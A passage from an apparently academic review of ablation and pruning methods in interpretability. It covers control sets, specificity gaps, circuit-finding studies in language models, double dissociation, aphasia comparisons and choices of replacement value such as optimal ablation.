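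The audit covers only part of what engineers do when they remove an expert. It compares experts that the router has already selected for a given token, whereas an engineer removes an expert from every token. The total harm then depends on how often the model uses the expert and how much each use matters. The first of the four statistics measures that frequency, which the audit leaves out by comparing only selected experts. It may be sensible to remove a rarely used expert even if it matters a great deal on the few tokens routed to it. Engmann and colleagues accept that their result does not show that pruning by such statistics fails in practice.

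Results from language models with interchangeable experts may not carry over to small image networks, and ConceptFlow did follow its observations with an intervention. But the audit's design would transfer easily. For each test image, a researcher could take one filter, cut its incoming connection with the highest correlation score, restore it, and then cut the one with the lowest. She would match the connections for weight size and compare the two changes in the logit difference over many images and filters. This would test the correlation score one connection at a time, well before the whole network collapses.

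## Comparing the damage with control sets and with other tasks

Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, and removing a few basic parts ruins performance on every task. A fall in accuracy after pruning may therefore be weak evidence that the pruned pathways specifically serve the task being studied. To show that they do, researchers need to compare the harm with that from removing comparable parts, and with the harm to other tasks. Both comparisons are needed because a set of pathways can pass one and fail the other.

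### Two formulas

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a formula for each comparison. For the first, they draw the control set at random: for a circuit of ten attention heads and two MLP blocks, it consists of ten other heads and two other blocks. They then compute

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(C) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

where acc(S) is the accuracy after ablating the circuit, acc(C) the accuracy after ablating the control set, and acc(∅) the accuracy of the intact model. Suppose a model scores 90% on addition, 20% without the circuit and 74% without the control set. Necessity is (74 − 20)/90, or 0.60. Ablating the circuit cost 70 points, but 16 of those would have gone with any parts of that number and kind. Despite its name, the formula measures only extra harm.

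The second formula compares a task's own circuit with the circuits for other tasks. If Δ_A^B is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, and there are n tasks, the specificity gap for task A is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

In the example, ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points. Suppose ablating the circuits for five other tasks, one at a time, lowers it by 66, 71, 62, 73 and 68 points, an average of 68. The difference is only 2 points, so the addition circuit matters hardly more to addition than the other circuits do, even though its necessity is 0.60.

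Other tasks' circuits are a stricter control than random parts because the same method selected them. If that method tends to pick parts that the whole model relies on, a comparison with other tasks' circuits will show it, but a comparison with random parts will not.

### Circuits in five language models

Li and Subramani applied both formulas to five models with two to four billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Two of their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers and evaluating logical expressions. In a third, indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a sentence about two people by naming the right one. The other three were multiple-choice tests: one about the colours of objects in a short passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

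To find circuits, they paired each prompt with a corrupted version that had a different right answer. Patching every part separately between the two would be slow, so they used two approximations. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) gives part c the score

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L(z_k)}{\partial a_c}$$

The first factor is the change in the part's activation between the prompt x and its corrupted version x′. The second estimates how sensitive L, the log-probability of the right answer, is to that activation, averaged over m = 5 points z_k on a line between the two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) also multiplies a change in activation by a measure of sensitivity, but calculates the sensitivity with rules that conserve credit from layer to layer.

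Li and Subramani listed the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each of 1,000 prompts per task. In their main results, a task's circuit consists of the parts on at least half of these lists. They set those parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (which they call components) as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and roughly 229,000 to 350,000 neurons. Li and Subramani also measured reuse, the average share of one prompt's list that the task's circuit covers.

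| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse between prompts (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, parts set to zero | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, parts set to their average | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, parts set to zero | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, parts set to their average | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

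Pruning component circuits reduced accuracy more than pruning control sets on every task except logical expressions, where some of the models already scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. This conclusion is much stronger for EAP-IG than for RelP, whose average necessity is only 0.11.

But the EAP-IG component circuits were barely selective between tasks, with a gap of 0.7 points. The RelP gap averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1 and 1.1 in the other three. The rerun with average values instead of zeros gave much the same results, so the pattern does not depend on that choice.

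The component circuits have small gaps because they share so many components. Li and Subramani measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits of different tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was.

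EAP-IG and RelP also produced largely different circuits for the same task and model, with an average index of 0.23, or about 37% of their components in common. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks are therefore more alike than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task, which raises a problem of identifiability as well as selectivity.

Ablating a task's neuron circuit harmed that task far more than others, but the circuit covers only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt, according to the same scores. On IOI, however, ablating the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. Li and Subramani then ablated sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features common to IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own highest-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least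 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Someone who pruned only the common features might have decided that the model did not need such features for the task.

The choice of corrupted prompts may also have made some circuits more alike. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted version only reorders the options, so that a different letter is correct. Parts that track the right letter therefore tend to score higher than parts that hold knowledge of science or colour, and we should expect the circuits for these tasks to overlap. The choice of prompts does not explain why they also overlap with the circuit for addition.

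### When too few parts are left for a control set

A simpler explanation for the 0.7-point gap is that the EAP-IG component circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's appendix shows that the top 10% of components for addition in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit includes about 24 of the 26. An MLP block is much larger than an attention head, so a ranking that counts each as one component is likely to rank the blocks higher. Ablating nearly all of them would probably ruin every task.

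This also undermines the control set, which should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. The addition circuit leaves no MLP blocks outside it in Llama 3.2 3B and about two in Gemma 2 2B. Li and Subramani's definition doesn't cover this case. If attention heads made up the shortfall, the comparison was between losing almost every MLP block and losing mostly heads, and the necessity of 0.56 would be weak evidence that EAP-IG had found the right components for a task. The neuron results are more trustworthy here because those circuits have at most thousands of neurons, which leaves hundreds of thousands for the control set.

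A good control set matches the pathways on whatever makes removal harmful in general, but not on involvement in the task, which the comparison is meant to detect. If the network has too few suitable parts left for a control set, the researcher needs to use a smaller circuit or divide the network into smaller parts. At 1% instead of 10%, for example, each prompt's list in Gemma 2 2B contains only about three MLP blocks.

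### Five attention heads for mathematics

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found attention heads that are much more selective than Li and Subramani's component circuits. Setting five of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads to zero lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 40.6 points on average, but lowered the average on four general tests by only 1.0 point. Setting five random heads to zero lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points.

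Testing every head separately would have taken 1,024 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead ablated random groups of heads and worked out each head's contribution from the results. They modelled the accuracies as

$$y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

where y lists the accuracy in each run, Φ records which heads were off, x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is everything the model leaves out. They estimated x with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large effects and so assigns most heads an effect of zero or close to it. For GSM8K, this took 100 runs with about 20 heads off in each.

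The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. But the 40.6-point drop does not depend on these assumptions, because Bair and colleagues ablated the five chosen heads together and measured the result on the full test set. Ablating the same heads lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate set of plain arithmetic problems, so the effect was not specific to one dataset. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 36.3 points.

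Two of the heads accounted for most of the loss. Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This independent finding is better evidence that the heads take part in arithmetic than a larger drop in accuracy would have been.

Scores on the general tests fell little partly because Bair and colleagues excluded what they call universal heads, which affect many tasks at once. Ablating one of these, in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the average score on the two mathematics tests by 81.3 points and the score on the general tests by 37.9 points. Ablating the five selective heads together lowered the same mathematics average by about 50 points. The study therefore shows that selective heads exist, but the model's mathematics also depends heavily on heads that are not selective. The five heads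 are not sufficient either, since the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and ablated most of the others.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. Bair and colleagues removed five of the model's 672 heads, which lowered its score by 40.8 points on GSM8K and 1.3 points on the general tests. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuit for addition in that model has about 60 components, including all 28 MLP blocks. A small set of heads can be selective even if a much larger set that includes the MLP blocks is not.

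The treatment of shared components also matters. Li and Subramani compared circuits two at a time and ablated only the components that belonged to one and not the other. On most tasks these exclusive components were still not selective, but on addition, ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Both studies therefore find selective components for arithmetic and agree more closely than you would expect from their headlines, though selectivity for arithmetic doesn't imply it for other skills. Bair and colleagues' results also vary widely. Ablating five heads chosen for programming lowered the score on a coding test by 49.0 points in Qwen 2.5 3B but by only 11.7 in Llama 3.1 8B.

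Li and Subramani keep the task the same and change the circuit they ablate, while Bair and colleagues' main comparison keeps the heads the same and changes the task. The second kind of comparison can make a pathway look selective when the task is just fragile. GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, while the general tests let the model choose between given answers. Removing random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points and each general test score by less than 3, so GSM8K is probably more fragile, but not by nearly enough to explain a difference of 40.6 to 1.0.

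Keeping the task fixed has the opposite weakness, because one circuit might simply be larger or more damaging than the rest. A hypothetical example shows that pathways can even pass both comparisons without any special link to the task:

| Parts ablated | Fall on mathematics | Fall on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics circuit | 40 points | 10 points |
| Reading circuit | 35 points | 5 points |

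Removing the mathematics circuit lowers accuracy more on mathematics than on reading, and it lowers mathematics accuracy more than removing the reading circuit does. But mathematics accuracy falls 30 points more than reading accuracy whichever circuit the researcher removes, and removing the mathematics circuit does 5 points more damage than removing the reading circuit on either task. Every number in the table can be explained by mathematics being the more fragile task and its circuit being the more damaging one to remove. The specificity gap is 5 points for mathematics and −5 for reading, so the average is zero.

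If a task's fragility and a circuit's harmfulness simply add up, averaging the gap over all tasks cancels differences of this kind, so the average gap is more informative than the gap for any one task. Averaging can still fail if accuracy hits a floor, because two circuits that both reduce accuracy on a task to zero look equally harmful, even if a finer measure would show that one does far more damage.

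### How much random removals vary

A matched control set is drawn at random, and the conclusion can depend on which set is drawn. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 24 layers. Six layers use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation on long texts. They compared removing the six ordinary attention layers with removing each of five randomly drawn sets of six layers.

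They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average prediction error, which is higher when the model predicts worse. Removing the attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing randomly drawn layers raised it to an average of 41,154 (standard deviation 81,609), about 66 times the perplexity without the attention layers.

That result comes from one draw. It included the first layer, which uses linear attention, and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, so they were less harmful on average than removing the attention layers. A random choice of six layers out of 24 includes the first layer a quarter of the time, so five draws will all miss it with probability 0.75⁵, or 24%. In those cases, the experiment would probably have given the opposite result. Borobia and colleagues identify the cause and advise caution about the comparison. A control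 set matched for position would have excluded the first layer, because the attention layers do not include it.

Accuracy did not show any of this. Averaged over five tests, it fell from 0.476 to 0.210 without the attention layers and to 0.206 without random layers. Borobia and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the amount and position of the damage matter, as well as the type of layer. But guessing would score about 0.2 on these tests, so both removals had already lowered accuracy as far as it was likely to fall.

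If b of n control sets do at least as much harm as the pathways, a simple estimate of how easily chance could produce the result is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+n}$$

With five control sets, p cannot be lower than 1/6, or 0.17, even if pruning the pathways does more harm than pruning any of the control sets. At least twenty sets are needed to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05. A very large effect is convincing with fewer. For example, pruning the five mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B caused an accuracy loss nearly six standard deviations above the average for random heads.

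### Transistors that matter to one game

Even if a pathway passes all these comparisons, that may not justify naming it after the task, for example by saying that the network does arithmetic there. Neuroscientists have long drawn this kind of conclusion from lesions, which are injuries to particular parts of the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this reasoning on a microprocessor, whose workings are fully known.

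"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" uses a simulation of the MOS 6507, the processor in an early Atari games console, that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. The paper treats three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. Disabling the transistors one at a time showed that some were necessary for only one of the games. The logic of lesion studies would suggest that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specifically responsible for that game.

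No part of the processor is dedicated to Donkey Kong, however. The rules of the game are in its program, and the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. A transistor can matter to only one of three games because the other two happen not to need what it does. Naming that transistor after the game is therefore wrong, even though the lesion result is causal, selective and repeatable.

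Whether damage appears selective depends on which tasks are tested. A fourth game that needed the same operation would have shown that the transistor was not specific to Donkey Kong. A researcher who wants to name a pathway by its function should include tasks that use the suspected operation for other purposes. The heads that attend to the numbers in a calculation might also be vital for copying a number from a passage or deciding which of two dates is earlier. If so, "finding numbers" would describe them better than "arithmetic", even though ablating them would still badly impair arithmetic.

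In the two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that ablating a single head reduced accuracy to near chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Performance on the general tests barely fell, but the same ablation also severely reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with a very similar format. They suggest that the head serves this kind of question rather than any particular subject. Without the MMLU result, they might have concluded that the head stored hazardous knowledge.

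### Double dissociation without separate modules

Neuropsychologists place particular weight on double dissociations, in which one injury impairs task A much more than task B and a different injury does the reverse. This pattern cannot be explained just by one task being more fragile, because each injury does more damage to a different task. Many have concluded that the two tasks depend on separate components, or modules.

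*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a double dissociation in a network without separate modules. The network read words by working out their meanings from their spelling. Its feed-forward connections ran from spelling to meaning, and its recurrent connections fed activity back so that a rough pattern of meaning could settle into a clearer one. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, Plaut gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words, so concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mostly impaired concrete words.

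Abstract and concrete words both used both sets of connections. The damage did reveal a real division of labour between forming a first pattern of meaning and refining it, although the test results suggest a division between abstract and concrete words. Interpretability researchers can misread a division of labour in the same way when they choose the tasks first and then name the pathways after them.

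Individual lesions in Plaut's network could also produce the opposite of the usual deficit, depending on which connections were damaged. A double dissociation can arise this way even without a division of labour. The network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* has a single route and a single mechanism, and its apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve.

Random lesions can produce a double dissociation by chance, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions of the same size, and that each lowers accuracy on two tasks by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6 and no correlation between the two drops. The difference between the drops then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Around 23 of the lesions will harm the first task at least 17 points more than the second, and around 23 will do the reverse.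 Choosing one lesion from each group gives a striking double dissociation. In practice, lesions that do more harm to one task usually do more harm to the other, which makes extreme differences rarer but does not eliminate them.

This matters for interpretability because many methods search possible sets of parts for the ones with the largest effects. Testing the chosen set on new questions, as Bair and colleagues did, guards against luck in the choice of questions. It doesn't fully answer the bell-curve objection, since a lesion from one of the tails may consistently do more harm to one task in that particular network. A better check is to train several networks and see whether the method keeps finding pathways with the same role.

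Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general guide to the structure of the mind, and that each inference from a deficit has to be judged on its own merits, alongside other evidence. The same standard is reasonable for pruning. Selective damage is still informative despite Plaut's result, because the two sets of connections did play different roles, but further evidence has to establish what those roles are.

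### Comparing a model's errors with those of stroke patients

The kind of mistake a damaged model makes may also be evidence. Two ablations can lower accuracy equally while one causes wrong answers close in meaning to the right ones and the other causes gibberish. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares such errors with those of people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage.

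The researchers disrupted layers of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, varying the layer, the share of it they disrupted and the amount of noise. They then gave the model two clinical tests, picture naming and sentence completion, and sorted its answers into the categories they used for patients, such as errors of meaning ("goat" for another animal) and errors of sound. Their archive covers 410 patients, but they analyzed only 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion, because the other records lacked transcribed errors or adequate brain data.

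The researchers had used the patients' data to train linear regressions that predicted damage in 24 brain regions from the proportions of each type of error. They entered the model's error proportions into these regressions to get a predicted brain lesion. They then averaged the actual lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. In the study's test against chance, the predicted lesion matched this average better than it matched the lesions of randomly chosen patients in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

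The procedure could succeed even if no part of the model resembles a part of the brain. The regressions predict a lesion from any set of error proportions, whatever produced them. If people with similar errors tend to have similar lesions, the prediction will tend to match the lesions of the five most similar patients. The researchers also included those patients when they trained the final regressions, which makes a match easier. A simple program that named pictures from a list and made errors at realistic rates might do just as well.

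The result suggests that the disrupted model often produces a mixture of errors within the range found in patients. This is informative, since its errors might have been unlike any patient's. But the matching test does not consider which layer was disrupted, so it cannot show what that layer normally does. A useful control would be to run the test on artificial error proportions from the same range and see how often they pass.

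Fridriksson and colleagues say that a match does not imply a shared mechanism. According to Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, Fridriksson also stresses that the correspondence is between patterns of failure, not actual structures. In the paper's introduction, however, he and his colleagues treat similar errors as evidence that a component performs computations related to those of the corresponding brain tissue. The matching test does not support that inference. Fridriksson also has a commercial interest in the method. ALLT.AI calls the method patented and names him as its chief executive in *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* (2026).

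Differences between the model and the patients may be more revealing than the similarities. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that disrupted versions of LLaVA reproduce many patients' overall error profiles, but make far fewer formal errors than the patients who make them most. A formal error is a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "hat" for "cat". LLaVA produces text and has no stage that plans the sounds of speech, so one would expect it to differ from patients on these errors.

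*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) tests this expectation. It derives its predictions from LLaVA's design before examining data from 88 patients naming 175 pictures. Errors of meaning should fall on the same pictures in patients and in the disrupted model, because both have to choose between words with related meanings, while formal errors should not. If formal errors do fall on the same pictures, the resemblance must have a cause other than a shared way of processing sounds, perhaps that some pictures are hard for anyone to name. The matching errors of meaning would then be weaker evidence too.

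## Separating the loss of a pathway from damage to the rest of the network

Control sets and other tasks can show that pruning a pathway does unusual harm, but not why. Accuracy may fall because the network has lost information it needs, or because the later layers now receive values they never received in training and process them badly. Saikumar and Varghese's pruned image network had the second problem, which is why resetting its normalisation statistics helped so much.

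*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of the information a pathway carried, from spoofing, the damage that the pathway's replacement value does to the rest of the network. The replacement value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the network's other activations and produce a combination that no training input produced.

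A simpler version of the adding network shows the difference. Suppose one unit holds the total and the output stage subtracts 9.5 from it. Other units then add 0.4 as a hint for "yes" or subtract 0.4 as a hint for "no", and the hint is right 70% of the time. The network answers yes if the result is above zero. It is always right because the total is at least 0.5 away from 9.5, so a hint of 0.4 cannot change the answer.

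If a researcher sets the total to zero, the result is around −9.5 whatever the hint, so the network always answers "no" and scores 50% on a balanced test set. If she sets it to the average total, about 9.3, the hint determines the answer and the network scores 70%. Both ablations delete the same information, so the extra 20-point loss from setting the total to zero is due to spoofing, because a total of zero is strong evidence for "no" and outweighs the hint.

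Pruning can't entirely avoid creating unfamiliar combinations of activations. As Li and Janson point out, the activations in a layer largely determine one another, so changing any one of them creates a combination that no input would produce. This matters only if the difference affects later layers. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect later computation, from pernicious divergence, which can bring hidden pathways into use. They left open how to classify a given case. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is difficult, which is that nobody knows beforehand which interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

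### Choosing a replacement value

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including any contribution that is the same on every input | Nothing | The constant contribution is part of the claim |
| Added noise | Some of the information, depending on the amount of noise | A blurred version of the original value | A rough first search for parts that matter |
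| Mean over reference inputs | Whatever varies among those inputs | Whatever they have in common | The claim is about a narrow task, and the background should stay intact |
| Resample (the value from another input) | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever they share | The claim is about one particular difference between inputs |
| Optimal constant | Everything that varies with the input | The constant that does the least harm | The question is how much the missing information itself costs |

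Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is often safer than replacing it with zero, but the mean can also be a value the unit doesn't normally produce. If a unit is always +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its mean is near zero, which neither kind of noun produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to test its circuits and repeats three criticisms of the method: it can take the model outside its normal range in an unprincipled way, it can affect measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation the model might need.

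Resampling gives a part a value that it really takes, but on a different input, so the model can end up answering for that input. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe a task in which the language model Pythia 2.8B has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, so guessing scores 33%. Accuracy was roughly 33% when they replaced every activation with its mean, and 0% when they took the activations from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport. The model was giving the other prompt's answer, so the lower score did not mean that resampling had done more damage.

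Pruning always uses zero. If a connection has weight w and receives the activation a(x) on input x, with average ā, its contribution is

$$w\,a(x) = w\bar a + w\,(a(x)-\bar a)$$

The first term is constant, and only the second can carry information about the input. Pruning removes both. A researcher can restore the first by adding wā to the receiving unit's bias, which turns pruning into mean ablation of that connection. This correction would be an easy way to check the collapse in *ConceptFlow*'s digit task. If the collapse largely disappeared, most of it came from shifted constants. If it remained, there would be a stronger case that the connections carried needed information.

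### A circuit for choosing between two names

Much of the evidence about ablation values comes from indirect object identification, one of the tasks Li and Subramani used. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads.

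The circuit has 26 heads, which carry out three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. At the end of the sentence, others use this signal to turn attention away from "John". A third group then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which take over the copying when the usual heads are ablated.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average activation as a constant. They therefore replaced activations with their averages over reference sentences that had the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes the information about which name is repeated, while preserving the grammar and the fact that a name comes next. Averages over the original sentences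 would have kept some of the answer, because every one of them repeats a name.

The intact model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit, this difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They did not ablate any MLP blocks in this test, so the 87% is the score of the circuit's 26 heads working with all the model's MLP blocks. Ablating every MLP block after the first left the model unable to do the task.

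### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson begin with a question: what is the best the model could have done on this task without the component? They answer it by replacing the component's value with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on an input X from the task D, and M_A(X, a) is its output with component A fixed at a. The loss 𝓛 measures how far apart these two outputs are, not how far either is from the correct label. There is no formula for a\*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

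No replacement that is independent of the input can do less harm on average than the least harmful constant. A random replacement's expected harm is an average of the harms done by different constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since all such replacements delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any harm beyond the minimum to spoofing.

This excess was large on the two-names task in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as setting the component to zero, 17.7% as much as resampling its value and 33.0% as much as replacing its value with the mean. By this measure, nearly nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component was spoofing.

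The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one they got by patching in activations from the same sentence with different names, a method that disturbs little else. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Li and Janson then ablated everything outside a circuit. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best they found under optimal ablation departed from the full model 62% less than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the circuit that Wang and colleagues had built by hand and the best alternatives. An automatic search using the other replacement values found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit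 of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods overstated the hand-built circuit's faults. That is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is about right, which these scores are supposed to test.

A low loss under optimal ablation can also mislead. The constants do not depend on the input, but they are fitted to the task and may supply information about the task. If "yes" were usually the right answer, for example, a fitted constant could push the model towards "yes". Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model did not use for the task, though they doubt that a model would have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task. The backup heads in this circuit are a reason to be less confident that dormant mechanisms are rare. The method also does not remove all spoofing, because a component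 that always conveys an exact value may have no neutral setting.

Optimal ablation is most useful as a lower limit on a component's importance. If performance drops substantially even when the best constant replaces the component's output, a badly chosen constant cannot explain the drop. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the component may be unimportant or another part of the network may have taken over its role.

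### How one circuit gets many scores

Miller and colleagues found that the 87% depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Anyone who ablates parts of a transformer has to make six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes (a part's output to everything after it), edges (its output to one later part) or whole branches from input to output
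- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to start from the normal input and destroy information, or start from an altered input and restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found no two that had made the same six choices. They then varied the choices for the two-names circuit, and scored it by the share of the model's logit difference that it recovered:

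$$\text{score} = \frac{F_{\text{right}} - F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}} - M_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

F is the ablated model's logits and M is the intact model's. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using resampled values instead of means lowered it, though the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit's specification, also lowered it. The score rose steadily as the mean included more reference sentences.

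The version closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges and respects the circuit's token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit leaves out parts that normally reduce the model's confidence, so this score isn't better than 100%.

The order of averaging also affects the circuit's score, which is its lead as a percentage of the intact model's. Suppose the intact model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the leads first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages instead.

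Scores for single sentences varied widely. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes occur easily when the intact model barely prefers either name. For example, if the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. A good average can therefore hide many sentences on which the circuit and the model behave quite differently. Reporting the spread of the leads themselves would be more informative, because it doesn't involve dividing by a number close to zero.

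These problems persist. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits by patching, then checks some of them with mean ablation. On a task of completing a computer function's documentation, circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B had an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while a circuit in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The circuits that held up under both methods generally kept most of the network's edges, which suggests that results become more sensitive to the method as more of the network is ablated. If so, the choice of method matters less when pruning a small pathway than when ablating everything else. Li and Subramani's results were stable when they replaced zeros with means, so researchers have to check each case.

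### A network whose program is known

Miller and colleagues tested whether a sufficiently careful method would reveal the one correct circuit. They used tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler instead of training. The compiler translates a short program into weights that carry it out exactly, so we know how the network works.

One of these networks reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the answers are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. An attention head in the second layer does the averaging. It receives the letter information through an MLP block. It also has an edge directly from the input, but uses only each letter's position in the string from that edge.

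Resampling and zeroing the direct edge give different circuits for the same network, and both results are correct. Resampling leaves the edge out of the circuit. The first position is first in every string, so the replacement value carries the same position information and the network works as before. Zeroing removes that information, so the network needs the edge and the circuit includes it.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic methods of finding circuits against the zero-ablation circuit, but the methods relied on resampling, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the resampling circuit instead, and had all three work with edges, each recovered it perfectly.

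They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On the two-names task, replacing activations with zeros suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing them with their means suits one who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the name. Researchers who prune a model should therefore say whether they count contributions that stay the same across prompts as part of the reasoning.

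### One weight that ruins a language model

In large language models, a constant contribution can matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting just one of Llama-7B's billions of weights, the "super weight", to zero made the model produce gibberish.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
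|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
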